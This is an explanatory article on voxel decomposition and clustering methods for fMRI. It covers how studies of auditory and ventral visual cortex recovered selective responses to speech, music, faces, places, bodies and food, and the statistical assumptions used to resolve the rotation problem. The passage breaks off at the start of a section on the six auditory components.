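# Voxel decomposition and the discovery of category-selective responses in human cortex

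## What fMRI measures and why mixed signals need a decomposition

Voxel decomposition is a method for analysing brain scans. Researchers record how strongly thousands of small blocks of brain tissue respond to a large set of sounds or pictures. An algorithm then searches for a few underlying response patterns that, added together in different proportions, reproduce the measurements. The algorithm gets no labels marking one recording as speech and another as running water. *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition* (Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott, 2015) introduced the method to study hearing, and *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex* (Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher, 2022) applied a version of it to vision. The two studies recovered known selective responses to speech, faces, places, bodies and written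 words, and found two with little precedent, to music and to food. *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) has since applied the same kind of analysis to artificial neural networks, whose internal activity is also plentiful and unlabelled.

### What a voxel response is

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into voxels, blocks of tissue typically a couple of millimetres on a side, and measures a signal from each one that depends on oxygen in the blood. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, they use more oxygen, and nearby vessels deliver more fresh blood than the extra activity requires. The amount of haemoglobin without oxygen therefore drops, which raises the signal. A voxel's response to a sound or picture is the size of this change, usually averaged over repeated presentations,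 so each voxel has one number per stimulus.

*What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) describes experiments on monkeys that combined fMRI with electrical recordings. The fMRI signal tracked a region's input and internal processing better than its output, and it could stay at full strength when the neurons had stopped firing, so it is not a measure of firing rate. Excitation and inhibition can also be hard to tell apart in the signal, and its size depends on how many neurons are active at once.

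A newer result suggests that falls in the signal are especially hard to interpret. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, estimated oxygen use in 40 people while they did mental arithmetic and other tasks. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. On average, rises in the signal matched changes in oxygen use better than falls did. Where the signal rose during arithmetic, blood flow increased by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%, roughly the ratio expected from the textbook account. Where the signal fell, neither changed much. Work on category responses mostly concerns rises in sensory cortex, where researchers first established the textbook account, so this result gives little reason to reject that work. It does suggest some caution about any model in which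 a brain area's characteristic response is negative.

The bigger problem here is voxel size. Norman-Haignere and colleagues note that a single voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. This is a problem only when populations with different preferences share a voxel, because the scanner measures just their combined activity. Smaller voxels would help, but not completely. Logothetis expected voxel volumes to shrink by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, which would still leave hundreds or thousands of neurons in each.

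### Comparing two categories

A voxel or region shows category selectivity when it responds much more strongly to one kind of stimulus than to others. Researchers usually look for it by choosing two categories in advance, such as faces and everyday objects, showing people many examples of both, and comparing the average responses in each voxel. They then map the voxels where the difference passes a statistical threshold. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used this kind of comparison in the 1990s to identify the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. In *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, Kanwisher (2017) credits the original paper's influence less to the finding than to the method it promoted, the functional localizer. This is a short scan that finds the candidate region in each person so that later experiments can measure its response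 to new stimuli.

The approach has worked very well. Similar comparisons located regions for places, bodies and words, and the results replicate across people and laboratories. Even Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024), who want the field to move on from category selectivity, call it "one of the great success stories of visual neuroscience" in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*.

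When researchers compare responses to two categories, they can find only the differences they thought to test. A neural population that responds to a third kind of stimulus will be missing from the map, or will show up as a weak preference for whichever category resembles that stimulus. As Kanwisher said in an MIT news article about the food study, "There could be other things that we might not think to look for."

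Testing only two categories can also make a preference look sharper than it is. Ritchie and colleagues took responses from a face-selective region in three people who had seen pictures of 720 kinds of object. When they averaged the responses to nine face concepts and to nine object concepts, they got the classic result of a high response to faces and a low response to objects. When they ranked all 720 by response strength, the responses declined smoothly, with no step between faces and everything else, and the top ten included animals and body parts as well as faces. The nine face concepts and nine object concepts had come from widely separated parts of this range.

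Pooling causes a different problem, as a study of faces and bodies shows. In *Discriminable spatial patterns of activation for faces and bodies*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2014) compared responses to each category with responses to houses and found that both activated largely the same part of the fusiform gyrus. A direct comparison of faces with bodies found no separate patch for either. Yet a more sensitive analysis could tell the two apart by their patterns across many voxels, so the voxels carried information about the difference that no single comparison of response strengths revealed.

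Pooling may also account for some of the smoothness that Ritchie and colleagues object to. A region that mixes a sharply selective population of neurons with a broadly responsive one will give a graded response, even though some of its neurons are sharply selective. In the music study, the most music-selective voxels had graded responses, while the underlying component was closer to all-or-nothing. Ritchie and colleagues reply that components from the large picture studies look graded too. One cannot settle this from raw voxels, which is a good reason to try to separate the signals mixed within them.

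### Writing voxels as weighted sums

The relation between neural activity and the blood signal is thought to be roughly linear. If so, a voxel that contains two populations should respond approximately as a weighted sum of the two, and the same holds for three populations or six. Voxel decomposition takes this literally and models every voxel as a mixture of the same few ingredients:

D ≈ RW

The data matrix D has one row per stimulus and one column per voxel, and each entry is that voxel's response to that stimulus. The response matrix R has one row per stimulus and one column per component. Each column is a response profile, which lists a component's responses to all the stimuli. The weight matrix W has one row per component and one column per voxel. Its entries, the voxel weights, specify how much each component contributes to each voxel. Multiplying R by W approximates each voxel's responses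 as a weighted sum of the response profiles, so D ≈ RW. The equality is only approximate because measurements are noisy and a few components never capture everything. Some papers write the remainder as a matrix E, so that D = RW + E.

A component is a profile together with its weights. Researchers hope it corresponds to a population of neurons, but the equation doesn't guarantee that.

Norman-Haignere and colleagues measured responses to 165 sounds in 11,065 voxels from ten people, so D held about 1.8 million numbers. With six components, R and W together hold only about 67,000.

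A toy example shows the method's potential and its limits. Suppose there are three sounds (music, speech and noise) and two populations. Population A responds only to music, while population B responds to all three sounds, but most strongly to music. Two voxels contain the two populations in different proportions. The last two rows of the table give another pair of profiles, A′ and B′, made by adding and subtracting the original profiles.

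| | Music | Speech | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Voxel 1 = 0.5A + 0.5B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Voxel 2 = 0.2A + 0.8B | 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| A′ = A + B | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B′ = A − B | 0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

A researcher who looked only at the voxels would see a mild preference for music. Voxel 1 responds 2.5 times as strongly to music as to speech, and voxel 2 about 1.6 times as strongly. The researcher could not tell from either ratio that part of the tissue does not respond to speech at all.

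Finding A and B would reveal the hidden selectivity, but goodness of fit cannot distinguish them from A′ and B′, which also reproduce both voxels exactly. Voxel 1 is 0.5A′, and voxel 2 is 0.5A′ − 0.3B′. If A and B are the true populations, one of them responds only to music, whereas if A′ and B′ are, neither does and one is suppressed by speech.

Scanning more voxels of the same kind would not help, because any voxel that contains an amount a of A and an amount b of B also contains (a + b)/2 of A′ and (a − b)/2 of B′. More generally, replacing R with RT⁻¹ and W with TW leaves their product unchanged for any invertible square matrix T. Statisticians call this the rotation problem because many of these replacements rotate the coordinate axes in the space of components. Going from A and B to A′ and B′ rotates the axes by 45 degrees, flips one of them, and rescales both. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem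 and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the same difficulty back to classical factor analysis, where it is called "factor rotation". The data determine the space that the components span but not the axes within it.

### Three assumptions that choose the axes

To get a single answer, one has to assume something about what real components look like. Three common methods make three different assumptions.

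Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the response profile that accounts for as much variation across voxels as possible, then the perpendicular profile that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. This gives a definite answer, but there's no particular reason to expect the brain's response profiles to be perpendicular. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) shows that PCA recovers the true components if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie in perpendicular directions. The toy populations fail the last condition because both respond to music, so PCA could not recover A and B however much data it had. PCA is still useful for finding how many components the data can support, and other methods often start from its output.

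Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the distribution of weights across voxels. The sum of independent quantities tends to have a more Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution than the quantities themselves. For example, rolls of one die are spread evenly, while totals of ten dice cluster around the middle. Suppose the true weights of A and B vary independently across thousands of voxels and are far from Gaussian, with most near zero and a few large. The weights of A′ and B′ are half-sums and half-differences of those weights, so they will look more Gaussian. ICA rotates the axes to make the weights as non-Gaussian as possible, and if these assumptions hold, this recovers A and B. Norman-Haignere and colleagues did this by running PCA and then rotating the result to maximize negentropy, a measure of distance from a Gaussian.

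ICA fails completely if the true weights are themselves Gaussian. Independent Gaussian weights of equal variance form a round cloud when plotted against each other, and the cloud looks the same from every angle. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, stresses that this exception is real, not an artefact of the proofs. Counting unknowns gives some intuition for why. Means, variances and covariances fully describe a Gaussian distribution. Six components yield only 21 distinct variances and covariances, but the mixing matrix that must be estimated from them has 36 entries. Non-Gaussian distributions carry extra information, which ICA uses.

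Forré notes that even when ICA succeeds, it does not determine the order, scale or sign of the components. Order and scale matter little here, but sign is more of a problem because flipping a component reverses the sign of all its responses and weights. Researchers normally choose the sign that makes most values positive. In pilot work with pictures, however, Khosla and colleagues found ICA components with substantial positive and negative parts under either choice. They also worried that neural populations sharing many of the same voxels might violate ICA's assumption of independence.

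They chose non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) instead, which forbids negative numbers in both R and W. This constraint is fairly natural biologically. A weight stands for how much of a population a voxel contains, which can't be negative, and responses in the part of visual cortex they studied usually increase after a picture appears. In the toy example, the constraint rules out B′, whose responses to speech and noise are −0.8 and −0.2.

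Non-negativity does not rule out C, the mirror image of B′, with responses of 0, 0.8 and 0.2. Voxel 1 is still 0.5A′, and voxel 2 is then 0.5A′ + 0.3C, with no negative numbers. The voxels can also be written as A + 0.5C and A + 0.8C, which recovers a pure music population but pairs it with the wrong second population. Non-negativity therefore excludes some decompositions but still allows several for these data.

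NMF solutions are not unique in general, according to *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), but they are unique up to order and scale if the entries of both matrices spread out widely enough. With two components, this means that some voxel must contain only A and another only B, and some stimulus must drive only A and another only B. The toy data meet neither requirement, since each voxel is mixed and no sound drives A alone. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), both matrices are unlikely to meet the condition in practice, which is why people add further constraints, such as a preference for sparse solutions with many values at or near zero. Khosla and colleagues used a Bayesian form of NMF whose starting assumptions favour small values.

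Marvi and colleagues tested how much this helps on artificial data built from components they had chosen. Sparse versions of NMF recovered those components best. When they rotated the data, PCA gave the same components after correction for the rotation, while NMF gave different ones. That sensitivity to rotation is desirable if the brain has preferred axes. However, the simulated components were sparse, so the test favored sparse methods.

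NMF also needs a data matrix without negative entries, but fMRI responses measured relative to their average include many negative values. Khosla and colleagues therefore subtracted each voxel's lowest response from all its responses. After that step, zero represents the voxel's weakest response, which is not quite the same as no response.

### What "hypothesis-free" leaves in

The title of the 2015 music and speech paper calls the method "hypothesis-free", which is accurate in the sense that the factorization uses no information about what the stimuli are or where the voxels sit. Shuffling the rows and columns of D would give the same components in shuffled order. If a profile is high for speech and low for everything else, or its weights cluster in one spot on the brain, that pattern does not come from the researchers labelling the data. But they made several choices before and after the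 factorization, and each affects what the analysis can find.

The stimulus set is the most obvious limit on what a decomposition can find. As Khosla and colleagues acknowledge, a decomposition cannot reveal selectivity for something that was never played or shown. It also cannot reveal selectivity for a property that doesn't vary across the stimuli. Norman-Haignere and colleagues never varied where their sounds came from, so their components could not show how the brain locates sounds. They sensibly started with sounds that people rated as common in daily life, then, guided by a hypothesis, added five clips of foreign speech to separate the sound of speech from its meaning.

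Researchers also choose which brain regions to analyze and which voxels to include. The auditory study started with a broad region around the auditory cortex and kept only the voxels that responded consistently from one scan to the next, 64% of those that responded to sound. The food study covered the ventral visual pathway, which runs along the underside of the brain. The same analysis of other visual areas' responses to the same pictures produced no food component.

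The studies chose the number of components in different ways. Norman-Haignere and colleagues settled on six, which explained over 80% of the repeatable variation and predicted held-out data better than larger numbers did. They warn against reading this as a count of what auditory cortex contains, since the number also depends on the scanner's resolution, the noise and the variety of the sounds. Khosla and colleagues used a statistical criterion to choose about twenty per person, then focused on the five most consistent across people. Marvi and colleagues fixed the number at twenty and report similar results with ten to thirty.

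The assumption used to choose the axes is also a hypothesis, though a more abstract one than "this region responds to faces". An investigator who assumes sparse, non-negative components will get components that are as sparse and non-negative as the data allow. Testing whether those components reflect how the brain is organized requires evidence from outside the factorization, such as responses to new stimuli or electrode recordings.

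Finally, a person has to name the response profile. The algorithm returns a list of numbers, and the person sorts the pictures by those numbers, sees pizza and broccoli at the top, and labels the component "food". Ritchie and colleagues argue that old assumptions about categories return at this step. For the food component, *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* proposes that the relevant property of food may be that we pick it up and handle it. Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, found that the component no longer preferred food to other objects when both appeared as cutouts on a white background.

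## Faces, places and bodies found by clustering voxels

The regions selective for faces, places, bodies and words cover only a small part of the ventral visual pathway, and by 2010 tests of other categories had mostly found weaker preferences or none. In *Data-driven functional clustering reveals dominance of face, place, and body selectivity*, Vul, Lashkari and colleagues (2012) asked whether the field had found the most prominent regions or "just the ones we have thought to look for".

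Comparing more pairs of categories could not settle this, because the number of possible preferences, such as one for cars and birds but not bicycles, grows exponentially with the number of stimuli. Researchers using standard analyses also look for patches of neighbouring voxels in similar places in everyone's brain, so they tend to dismiss a scattered population as noise.

The group instead sorted voxels by their response profiles. *Discovering Structure in the Space of fMRI Selectivity Profiles* (Lashkari, Vul and colleagues, 2010) introduced the method for experiments with many stimuli, and the 2012 study applied it to individual pictures. This form of clustering puts each voxel in a single group with a shared profile instead of treating it as a mixture.

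### Sorting voxels by the shape of their responses

A voxel's raw response size depends partly on things that have nothing to do with its preferences, such as how close it is to a large blood vessel or to the scanner's receiving coil. Lashkari and colleagues removed these differences by dividing each voxel's list of responses, b, by its length (the square root of the sum of the squared responses):

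s = b / ‖b‖

A voxel with responses of 2, 1 and 1 to faces, bodies and scenes has the same s as a voxel with responses of 4, 2 and 2. Each voxel becomes a point on a sphere, and its position depends on the relative sizes of its responses, not on their overall strength.

They then fitted a mixture model, which assumes that the points gather around K centres:

P(s) = Σₖ qₖ C(λ) exp(λ s·mₖ)

Here mₖ is the centre of cluster k, a response profile of length one, and qₖ is roughly the share of voxels in that cluster. The product s·mₖ is largest when the voxel's profile points in the same direction as the centre. The parameter λ sets how tightly voxels cluster around their centres and is the same for all clusters, while C(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The model is the equivalent of a mixture of Gaussians for points on a sphere.

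The fitting algorithm first computes the probability that each voxel belongs to each cluster, given the current centres. It then moves each centre to the average of all the voxels, weighted by those probabilities, and rescales it to length one. It repeats these two steps until the centres converge.

The calculation doesn't use the voxels' locations, so two voxels at opposite ends of the pathway can join the same cluster. The researchers could also pool voxels from all the participants without aligning their brains, since everyone had seen the same stimuli.

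Such an algorithm returns K clusters from any data, even pure noise, so the researchers needed a way to tell which clusters were reliable. They clustered the voxels pooled across people, then each person's voxels separately. They paired each cluster from the pooled data with one cluster from each person, choosing the pairs with the highest total correlation. A pooled cluster's consistency score is its average correlation with the clusters paired with it.

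Because the pairing procedure looks for the best matches, even random data score above zero. To find out how high scores could go by chance, Vul and colleagues kept each person's responses intact but shuffled the picture labels differently for each person, so that one person's first face might line up with another's third scene. This test is fairly strict, because a cluster that is real in one person but not shared with the others will fail it.

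### From eight categories to 69 pictures

*In Search of Functional Specificity in the Brain*, a doctoral thesis (Lashkari, 2011), describes the first experiment in detail. Six people saw blocks of pictures from eight categories: animals, bodies, cars, faces, scenes, shoes, trees and vases. (A caption in the 2012 paper gives the number of people as eleven.) Each category had two sets of different pictures, and in the main analysis the algorithm treated the 16 sets as unrelated conditions.

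With K set to ten, one cluster preferred faces, two preferred bodies and two preferred scenes. These five held about a fifth of the voxels. Their responses to the two sets from any one category were nearly identical, so the clustering had in effect paired the sets by category. The clusters also largely agreed with the standard maps. On average, 94% of the voxels in the body cluster and 78% of those in the face cluster fell inside the region identified by an ordinary comparison with objects. For scenes the figure was 57%.

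That experiment still began with eight categories that the researchers had chosen and grouped. In the 2012 study, Vul and colleagues made every picture its own condition. Eleven people saw 69 pictures from nine categories, the earlier eight plus tools. Each category had eight pictures except vases, which had five. Each picture appeared for 1.5 seconds and drifted slightly left or right, and participants pressed a button to report the direction. Each voxel now had 69 responses, which the researchers estimated was enough to distinguish about 10¹⁹ profiles.

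They again asked for ten clusters. Seven were consistent across people (p < 0.001), and the top three responded most strongly to bodies, faces and scenes. To check these labels, the researchers took the category of the picture that drove each cluster most strongly as its proposed preference, then tested how well the cluster's ranking of the other 68 pictures separated that category from the rest. All three clusters passed this test. The preferences also held when the researchers formed the clusters using half of the pictures and measured responses to the other half.

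The figure of 10¹⁹ makes this result look stronger than it is. The pictures came in nine groups whose members look alike, so almost any neurons sensitive to shape will respond similarly to eight cars or eight faces. Profiles that follow category boundaries were therefore more likely to appear than most of the 10¹⁹. It is fairer to ask why only some of the nine categories got their own cluster, and on that question the evidence is still good. Cars, shoes, tools and trees had as many pictures as faces did, but none of them produced a consistent cluster. Visual similarity can't fully explain the difference, because the cars resembled one another pixel by pixel, just as the faces did. When the researchers clustered voxels from occipital cortex, where earlier stages of visual processing take place, the face, body and scene profiles did not appear.

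The result does not show which property of a face or a scene matters, since the faces in the experiment were also round, and the scenes, unlike the objects, filled the whole frame. Watson, Andrews and Hartley (2017), in *A data driven approach to understanding the organization of high-level visual cortex*, sorted more than 100,000 scene images by visual properties such as orientation and spatial frequency, and picked sets that did not correspond to the usual kinds of scene. The sets still produced distinct patterns of response in the parahippocampal place area, the best-known scene region, so the region's responses depend on more than the type of scene. Because all the images were scenes, the study doesn't show that simple visual properties alone explain the region's preference for scenes over objects.

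The pictures included no written words, so the study could not test whether word selectivity was as prominent as selectivity for faces, places and bodies. They also included no food, so the study could not have found the food-selective response that Khosla and colleagues and *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* later reported.

### What the other clusters looked like

The table combines the consistency scores in Lashkari's thesis with the cluster sizes that Vul and colleagues report.

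| Cluster | Response | Consistency score | Average voxels per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bodies, including animals | 0.76 | 189 |
| 2 | Faces | 0.73 | 302 |
| 3 | Scenes | 0.70 | 441 |
| 4 | Similar to early visual cortex | 0.60 | 353 |
| 5 | Bodies and animals, but not faces | 0.55 | 842 |
| 6 | Similar to early visual cortex | 0.51 | 1,026 |
| 7 | Similar to early visual cortex | 0.49 | 1,329 |
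| 8–10 | Not consistent across people | 0.21–0.32 | 414 in total |

The highest score in the shuffled data was 0.36. The "dominance" in the paper's title refers to the consistency of the three category clusters, not their size, as together they held only about 19% of the voxels.

Clusters 4, 6 and 7 are easy to explain because their profiles had correlations above 0.8 with profiles from occipital cortex, and their voxels lay mainly at the back of the brain. The clusters that failed the test varied widely in size between people. Cluster 8, for instance, had 2,461 voxels in one person and none in another.

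Cluster 5 is more puzzling because it responded strongly to bodies and animals, which suggests a preference for living things, but weakly to faces and trees. Its voxels formed a largely continuous area on the side of the brain, in roughly the same place in each person, close to face-selective voxels and sometimes interleaved with them. It was nearly as large as the three category clusters combined. Vul and colleagues had no explanation for it and took it as an example of their method's main weakness, which is that it finds response profiles without showing how to interpret them.

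The number of clusters was also a problem. When the researchers used 15, 20 or 25 clusters instead of ten, the familiar profiles remained, but some split into near-duplicates. With 25, for example, there were two slightly different clusters for bodies and animals. Most of the other new clusters came from splitting the large unselective ones.

The consistency test did not determine the right number of clusters. Lashkari found 13 consistent clusters when asking for 15, and 27 when asking for 30. Standard measures of model fit kept improving up to several hundred clusters. *Search for patterns of functional specificity in the brain* (Lashkari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2012) presents a more elaborate model that estimates the number from the data. In the thesis version, this model found 25 clusters in data from ten of the eleven people, and 17 and 23 when Lashkari split those ten into two groups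 of five. The estimate also depended on settings chosen in advance.

Clusters selective for bodies, faces and scenes appeared again in this model, so these three known preferences look robust, though the total number of clusters does not mean much. Among the pictures without human faces, the three most likely to activate the face cluster showed animals with large faces, which fits a graded preference better than a strict category boundary. Another cluster responded less to faces than to everything else, a pattern that Lashkari had not seen reported before.

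### One profile per voxel

Lashkari explains that clustering and decomposition both approximate the data as a product of two matrices, D ≈ RW in the notation used above. Clustering adds the condition that each column of W has only one non-zero entry, so each voxel gets a single response profile, multiplied by a number that sets its overall strength.

Because clustering allows each voxel only one non-zero weight, it needs no further assumption to solve the rotation problem. Rotating the axes would generally give each voxel several non-zero weights, so only the order and scale of the profiles remain free.

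However, clustering cannot separate populations that share a voxel. For example, one population might respond only to faces (1, 0 and 0 to faces, bodies and scenes), while another responds equally to all three (1, 1 and 1). If every voxel contains both, and the face population's share ranges from 10% to 50%, the voxels' responses range from (1, 0.9, 0.9) to (1, 0.5, 0.5).

A cluster's centre is an average of voxels, so it must lie within that range. Every cluster will respond at least half as strongly to bodies and scenes as to faces, however many clusters the researchers ask for and however much data they collect. Adding clusters only divides the range into smaller pieces. If real voxels form continuous ranges like this one, that could partly explain why Lashkari's measures of fit kept improving, although a poor model of the noise could have the same effect.

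A weighted-sum model can use component profiles that lie outside the range of the voxel profiles. In the example, components with profiles of 1, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 reproduce every voxel exactly, even though no voxel has either profile. The rotation problem returns, since other pairs of profiles fit equally well, but the pure face response (1, 0, 0) is at least one of the possible solutions.

The membership probabilities in the mixture model don't solve this problem. If a voxel has a 60% probability of belonging to the face cluster and a 40% probability of belonging to the body cluster, its assignment is uncertain, but under the model it still belongs entirely to one of them.

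Lashkari knew about this difference and still preferred clustering. Suppose many voxels respond to both faces and bodies. ICA might describe them as the sum of a face component and a body component, and list only those two. Clustering could give these voxels a group of their own, which Lashkari thought was the right description for someone looking for selectivity. This objection has some merit, because if single neurons respond to both categories and their profile is exactly the sum of the face and body profiles, a weighted sum can describe them without a third component and will miss them.

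A voxel may respond to two categories because its neurons each respond to both or because it contains a separate population for each. Its response looks the same either way, so the overlap between face and body responses that Kim and colleagues found on the fusiform gyrus could have either cause. Some mixing of populations seems very likely in voxels this large, so modeling each voxel as a weighted sum of response profiles is probably a better starting point than assigning it to a single cluster.

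Lashkari also compared the two approaches on the 69-picture data. ICA produced ten components, of which only one, for bodies, looked even somewhat category-selective. This is weak evidence against weighted sums in general, because the version of ICA used assumed that each component occupied exactly the same place in everyone's brain. Face, body and scene regions vary in position from person to person, and the ICA results changed considerably when Lashkari adjusted the alignment. ICA can work without alignment if researchers place everyone's voxels side by side in one matrix, as Norman-Haignere and colleagues later did with their sound data.

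The clusters left much of the variance in voxel responses unexplained. Vul and colleagues report that the average profile accounted for 48% of the variance within the body cluster, 37% within the face cluster and 31% within the scene cluster. These figures overstate the fit, because the algorithm had grouped the voxels by similarity. Much of the remaining variance must be noise, but some could come from voxels containing different mixtures of the same populations. Clustering treats those differences as random scatter around the cluster's centre. It also cannot show, on its own, whether cluster 5 is such a mixture or a distinct population.

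Because of this limit, clustering would have missed a clearly music-selective response. The voxels that Norman-Haignere and colleagues measured had graded responses to music, so any cluster centre averaged from them would have been graded too.

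## Speech and music components in responses to 165 sounds

Norman-Haignere and colleagues analyzed responses in auditory cortex with a method that, unlike clustering, can separate populations of neurons that share voxels. They found six components, one of which responded strongly to music and weakly to nearly everything else.

In *Human Auditory Cortex*, a lecture to students at MIT, Kanwisher says that researchers had agreed on only one thing about how auditory cortex is organized, which was tonotopy. Primary auditory cortex, where cortical processing of sound begins, has a map of frequency, with some patches preferring low frequencies and others high ones. There was no consensus about the areas around it.

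### Choosing the sounds and voxels

The researchers began with two-second recordings of 280 everyday sounds. Online listeners tried to identify each sound from ten options, and the researchers dropped the 42 that were hard to recognize. A second group rated how often they heard the remaining 238 in daily life. The researchers kept the 160 most common, with a man speaking ranked first and a flushing toilet second, and added five clips of foreign speech to make 165.

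Kanwisher argues that hearing has an advantage over vision here, because nobody could show a person in a scanner every kind of thing there is to see, but there are only a couple of hundred kinds of sound that people hear often and can recognize from a two-second clip. That number seems right for kinds as broad as "dog barking", although each covers a lot of variety. The short clips also exclude anything that takes longer to hear, such as a verse of a song.

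Ten people aged 19 to 27 took part. All were native English speakers, and none had had formal musical training in the previous five years. Each completed two scanning sessions of about an hour and a half, and eight came back for a third.

In each session, listeners heard every sound in a single block of five repetitions. The scanner took images between repetitions so that its noise would not mask the sounds. One repetition in each block was quieter than the others, and listeners pressed a button when they noticed it. This gave them a reason to attend as closely to everyday sounds, such as a vacuum cleaner, as to a pop song. Without such a task, a stronger response to music might just have reflected greater interest in it.

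The team then looked for voxels that responded to sound and did so consistently. They compared each voxel's list of 165 responses in the first session, v₁, with its list in the second, v₂:

r = 1 − ‖v₁ − p‖ / ‖v₁‖

Here p is the projection of v₁ onto v₂, the part of v₁ that a rescaled copy of v₂ can reproduce. The score r is one when the two lists are proportional and zero when they are orthogonal. The analysis included the 11,065 voxels with r of at least 0.3.

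Unlike an ordinary correlation, the score r takes a voxel's average response into account. Many voxels in primary auditory cortex respond strongly and almost equally to every sound. Most of the variation in their responses is noise, so they correlate weakly between sessions, and a cut-off on correlation would have removed many of these voxels. Using r keeps them because a steady response counts as consistent.

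### Rotating towards the least Gaussian weights

Fitting D ≈ RW leaves the axes free to rotate, so the algorithm needs two steps, one to fit the data and another to choose the axes. In the first step, PCA approximates the data matrix as

D ≈ USV

U contains six principal response profiles, and V contains their weights across the 11,065 voxels. S is a diagonal matrix whose entries reflect how much of the data each profile accounts for. The rows of V are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

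Whitening makes the second step much easier. Independent weights must be uncorrelated, and once the weights are whitened, only rotations and sign flips keep them uncorrelated with equal variance. The second step therefore has to find only 15 angles, one for each pair of components, instead of 36 matrix entries.

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, show with an example why whitening is not enough. Two weights take the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. They are uncorrelated but not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the four points the coordinates (±0.71, ±0.71), and knowing one coordinate no longer helps to guess the other. PCA cannot choose between the two sets of axes because the correlation is zero in both.

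The shapes of the weight distributions distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones. On the original axes, each weight is 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time. On the rotated axes, each weight takes only two values. The distribution on the original axes peaks in the middle and is closer to a bell curve, because each weight there is a sum or difference of the two independent weights on the rotated axes.

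Hyvärinen and Oja give two rules from which one can work out how much closer to a Gaussian a mixture is than its parts. They use kurtosis, which for a quantity y with a mean of zero and a variance of one is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

where E stands for the average. Kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian, positive for distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails, and negative for flat ones. The kurtosis of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a quantity by α multiplies its kurtosis by α⁴. Suppose two independent components, s₁ and s₂, both have kurtosis k. An axis at an angle θ to the first one picks up the mixture s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, whose kurtosis is

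k(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

This kurtosis is k when the axis lines up with either component and k/2 halfway between them. In the four-point example, it is −2 on the independent axes and −1 on the others. An equal mixture of six such components would have a kurtosis of k/6. Rotating the axes until the weights are as far from Gaussian as possible therefore undoes the mixing.

Kurtosis can miss a distribution that differs from a Gaussian mainly by being lopsided. Norman-Haignere and colleagues used negentropy, which detects any kind of departure:

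J(y) = H(y_gauss) − H(y)

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity's values are, and y_gauss is a Gaussian with the same variance as y. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so J is zero for a Gaussian and positive for any other distribution.

Standard ICA programs approximate negentropy with a formula that works best for certain shapes of distribution. The team instead estimated it directly from a histogram of each component's weights, which requires a lot of data. The algorithm's original documentation, reproduced on PyPI with the Python version *npica*, recommends about 10,000 data points. The team had slightly more than that after pooling voxels from all ten people.

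The algorithm takes two components at a time, tries a grid of rotations and keeps the one with the highest total negentropy. It works through the pairs repeatedly until no rotation improves the total, then combines the rotations into one matrix T. The final weights are W = TV, and the response profiles are R = UST⁻¹.

### Why the weights might be far from Gaussian

This procedure works only if the true weights are non-Gaussian. The researchers argue that they would be if neurons with similar preferences sit close together, because each population would then contribute a lot to a few voxels and very little to the rest. A histogram of its weights would have a tall peak near zero and a long tail on one side, so the distribution would be sparse and skewed.

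If music-selective neurons were instead scattered at random through auditory cortex, every voxel would contain almost the same share of them, because each voxel holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. The small differences between voxels would follow a bell curve, and ICA could easily miss the population even if its neurons were highly selective.

The team tested the assumption that the component weights are non-Gaussian, using data not used to find the components. The weights of all six components were more skewed and more sparse than a Gaussian, and a distribution with adjustable skew and sparsity fitted them better than a Gaussian (p < 0.01 in each case). The algorithm did not force this result, because it also allowed distributions flatter than a Gaussian. Purely Gaussian populations could not have produced it either, because weighted sums of Gaussian quantities are also Gaussian. The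 test does not cover ICA's other assumption, that the weights of different components vary independently.

The assumption that weights are uncorrelated may well be wrong for real populations of neurons. If neurons that respond to pitch tend to occupy the same voxels as neurons that respond to music, their weights will be correlated, and an algorithm that relies on this assumption could distort both components. The researchers therefore repeated all their analyses with a second algorithm.

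This method assumes that each component's weights follow a Gamma distribution, which excludes negative values. With this assumption as its prior, it looks for the response profiles that make the measured data most likely, averaging over all possible sets of weights.

The researchers took the idea from Liang, Hoffman and Mysore's model of audio recordings in *A Generative Product-of-Filters Model of Audio* (2013). That model uses a Gamma distribution with a single parameter, α, a mean of one and a variance of 1/α. When α is small, most weights are close to zero and a few are large. As α grows, the weights cluster symmetrically around one. Each component has its own α, so one population can be confined to a few voxels while another is spread widely.

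The second algorithm's prior treats the components as independent, but the weights it infers from the data can still be correlated. It found response profiles and weights very similar to those from the first algorithm. This agreement is reassuring because the first algorithm required uncorrelated weights and allowed negative ones, while the second allowed correlated weights and required them to be non-negative. It would be more reassuring if the two methods shared fewer assumptions. Both start from independent components and rely on non-Gaussian weights to choose the axes, so an error in either assumption could distort both sets of results in the same way.

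### The six components

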